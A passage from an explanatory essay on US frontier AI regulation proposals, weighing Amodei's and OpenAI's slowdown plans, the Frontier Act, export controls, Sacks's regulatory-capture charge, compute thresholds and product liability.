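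The government already interferes without such a law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that officials ended the June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within weeks through informal negotiations. They cite legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law, and they want Congress to create an expert agency. An agency with published rules and decisions that courts can review would probably be harder to abuse than private negotiations with the White House, but not by much if the president could dismiss its leaders at will.

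The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Because the secretary serves the president, the bill would leave much of the power in the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities. A worldwide ban could prevent both state and company dominance, but an American ban alone would leave China free to continue. Legislation will be more likely to pass when Democrats take control of Congress in January (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026), though President Trump may oppose it.

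Competition from China also limits how far the United States can slow down alone. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of that lead, and it would apply to every significantly better model. He therefore supports three bills to tighten export controls, which legislators are trying to add to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. His plan to slow down at home thus depends on export controls, which China regards as hostile.

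OpenAI's limit would instead let competitors eventually catch up, because the leader would have to stop at a fixed level while others continued up to it. That would protect the world from dominance by one company or country, but only if every serious competitor stopped at the same level. An American government that wanted to stay ahead of China would have little reason to accept the limit.

### The charge of regulatory capture

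David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. He argues that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. Trump made almost the opposite complaint in September, writing that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

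Amodei replies that the regulation he supports applies entirely or mostly to frontier companies. A critic quoted by Hot Air answers that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about 1 percent of what today's leading models use. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. To use made-up figures, if a leading model cost $1 billion to train and a model at the 1 percent threshold cost $10 million, a $5 million audit of each would add 0.5 percent to the cost of the leading model and 50 percent to the cost of the smaller one. If the critic is right about the draft, Sacks has a good objection to that threshold, though not to regulating the largest models.

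Safety advocates separately argue that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. This risk may justify some tests for small models, but it does not support Amodei's claim that the burden falls on the largest companies. The Frontier Act offers a compromise by basing a company's duties on its revenue and resources.

Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability would cost a small company little until its product caused harm, and officials would not decide which models companies may build. It would work reasonably well for ordinary accidents, but a lawsuit would come too late to stop a coup. *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that Amodei would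 keep liability alongside the new rules, so a company that followed them could still be sued.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different worry about who makes the rules. He agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. This objection applies even more to OpenAI's plan, under which the companies would agree on the limits themselves. Amodei's self-interest doesn't make his proposal wrong, and his law would let outsiders examine Anthropic's own unreleased models. But that self-interest gives Congress a good reason to set the thresholds without relying on Anthropic's draft, and to choose evaluators whom no AI company pays.
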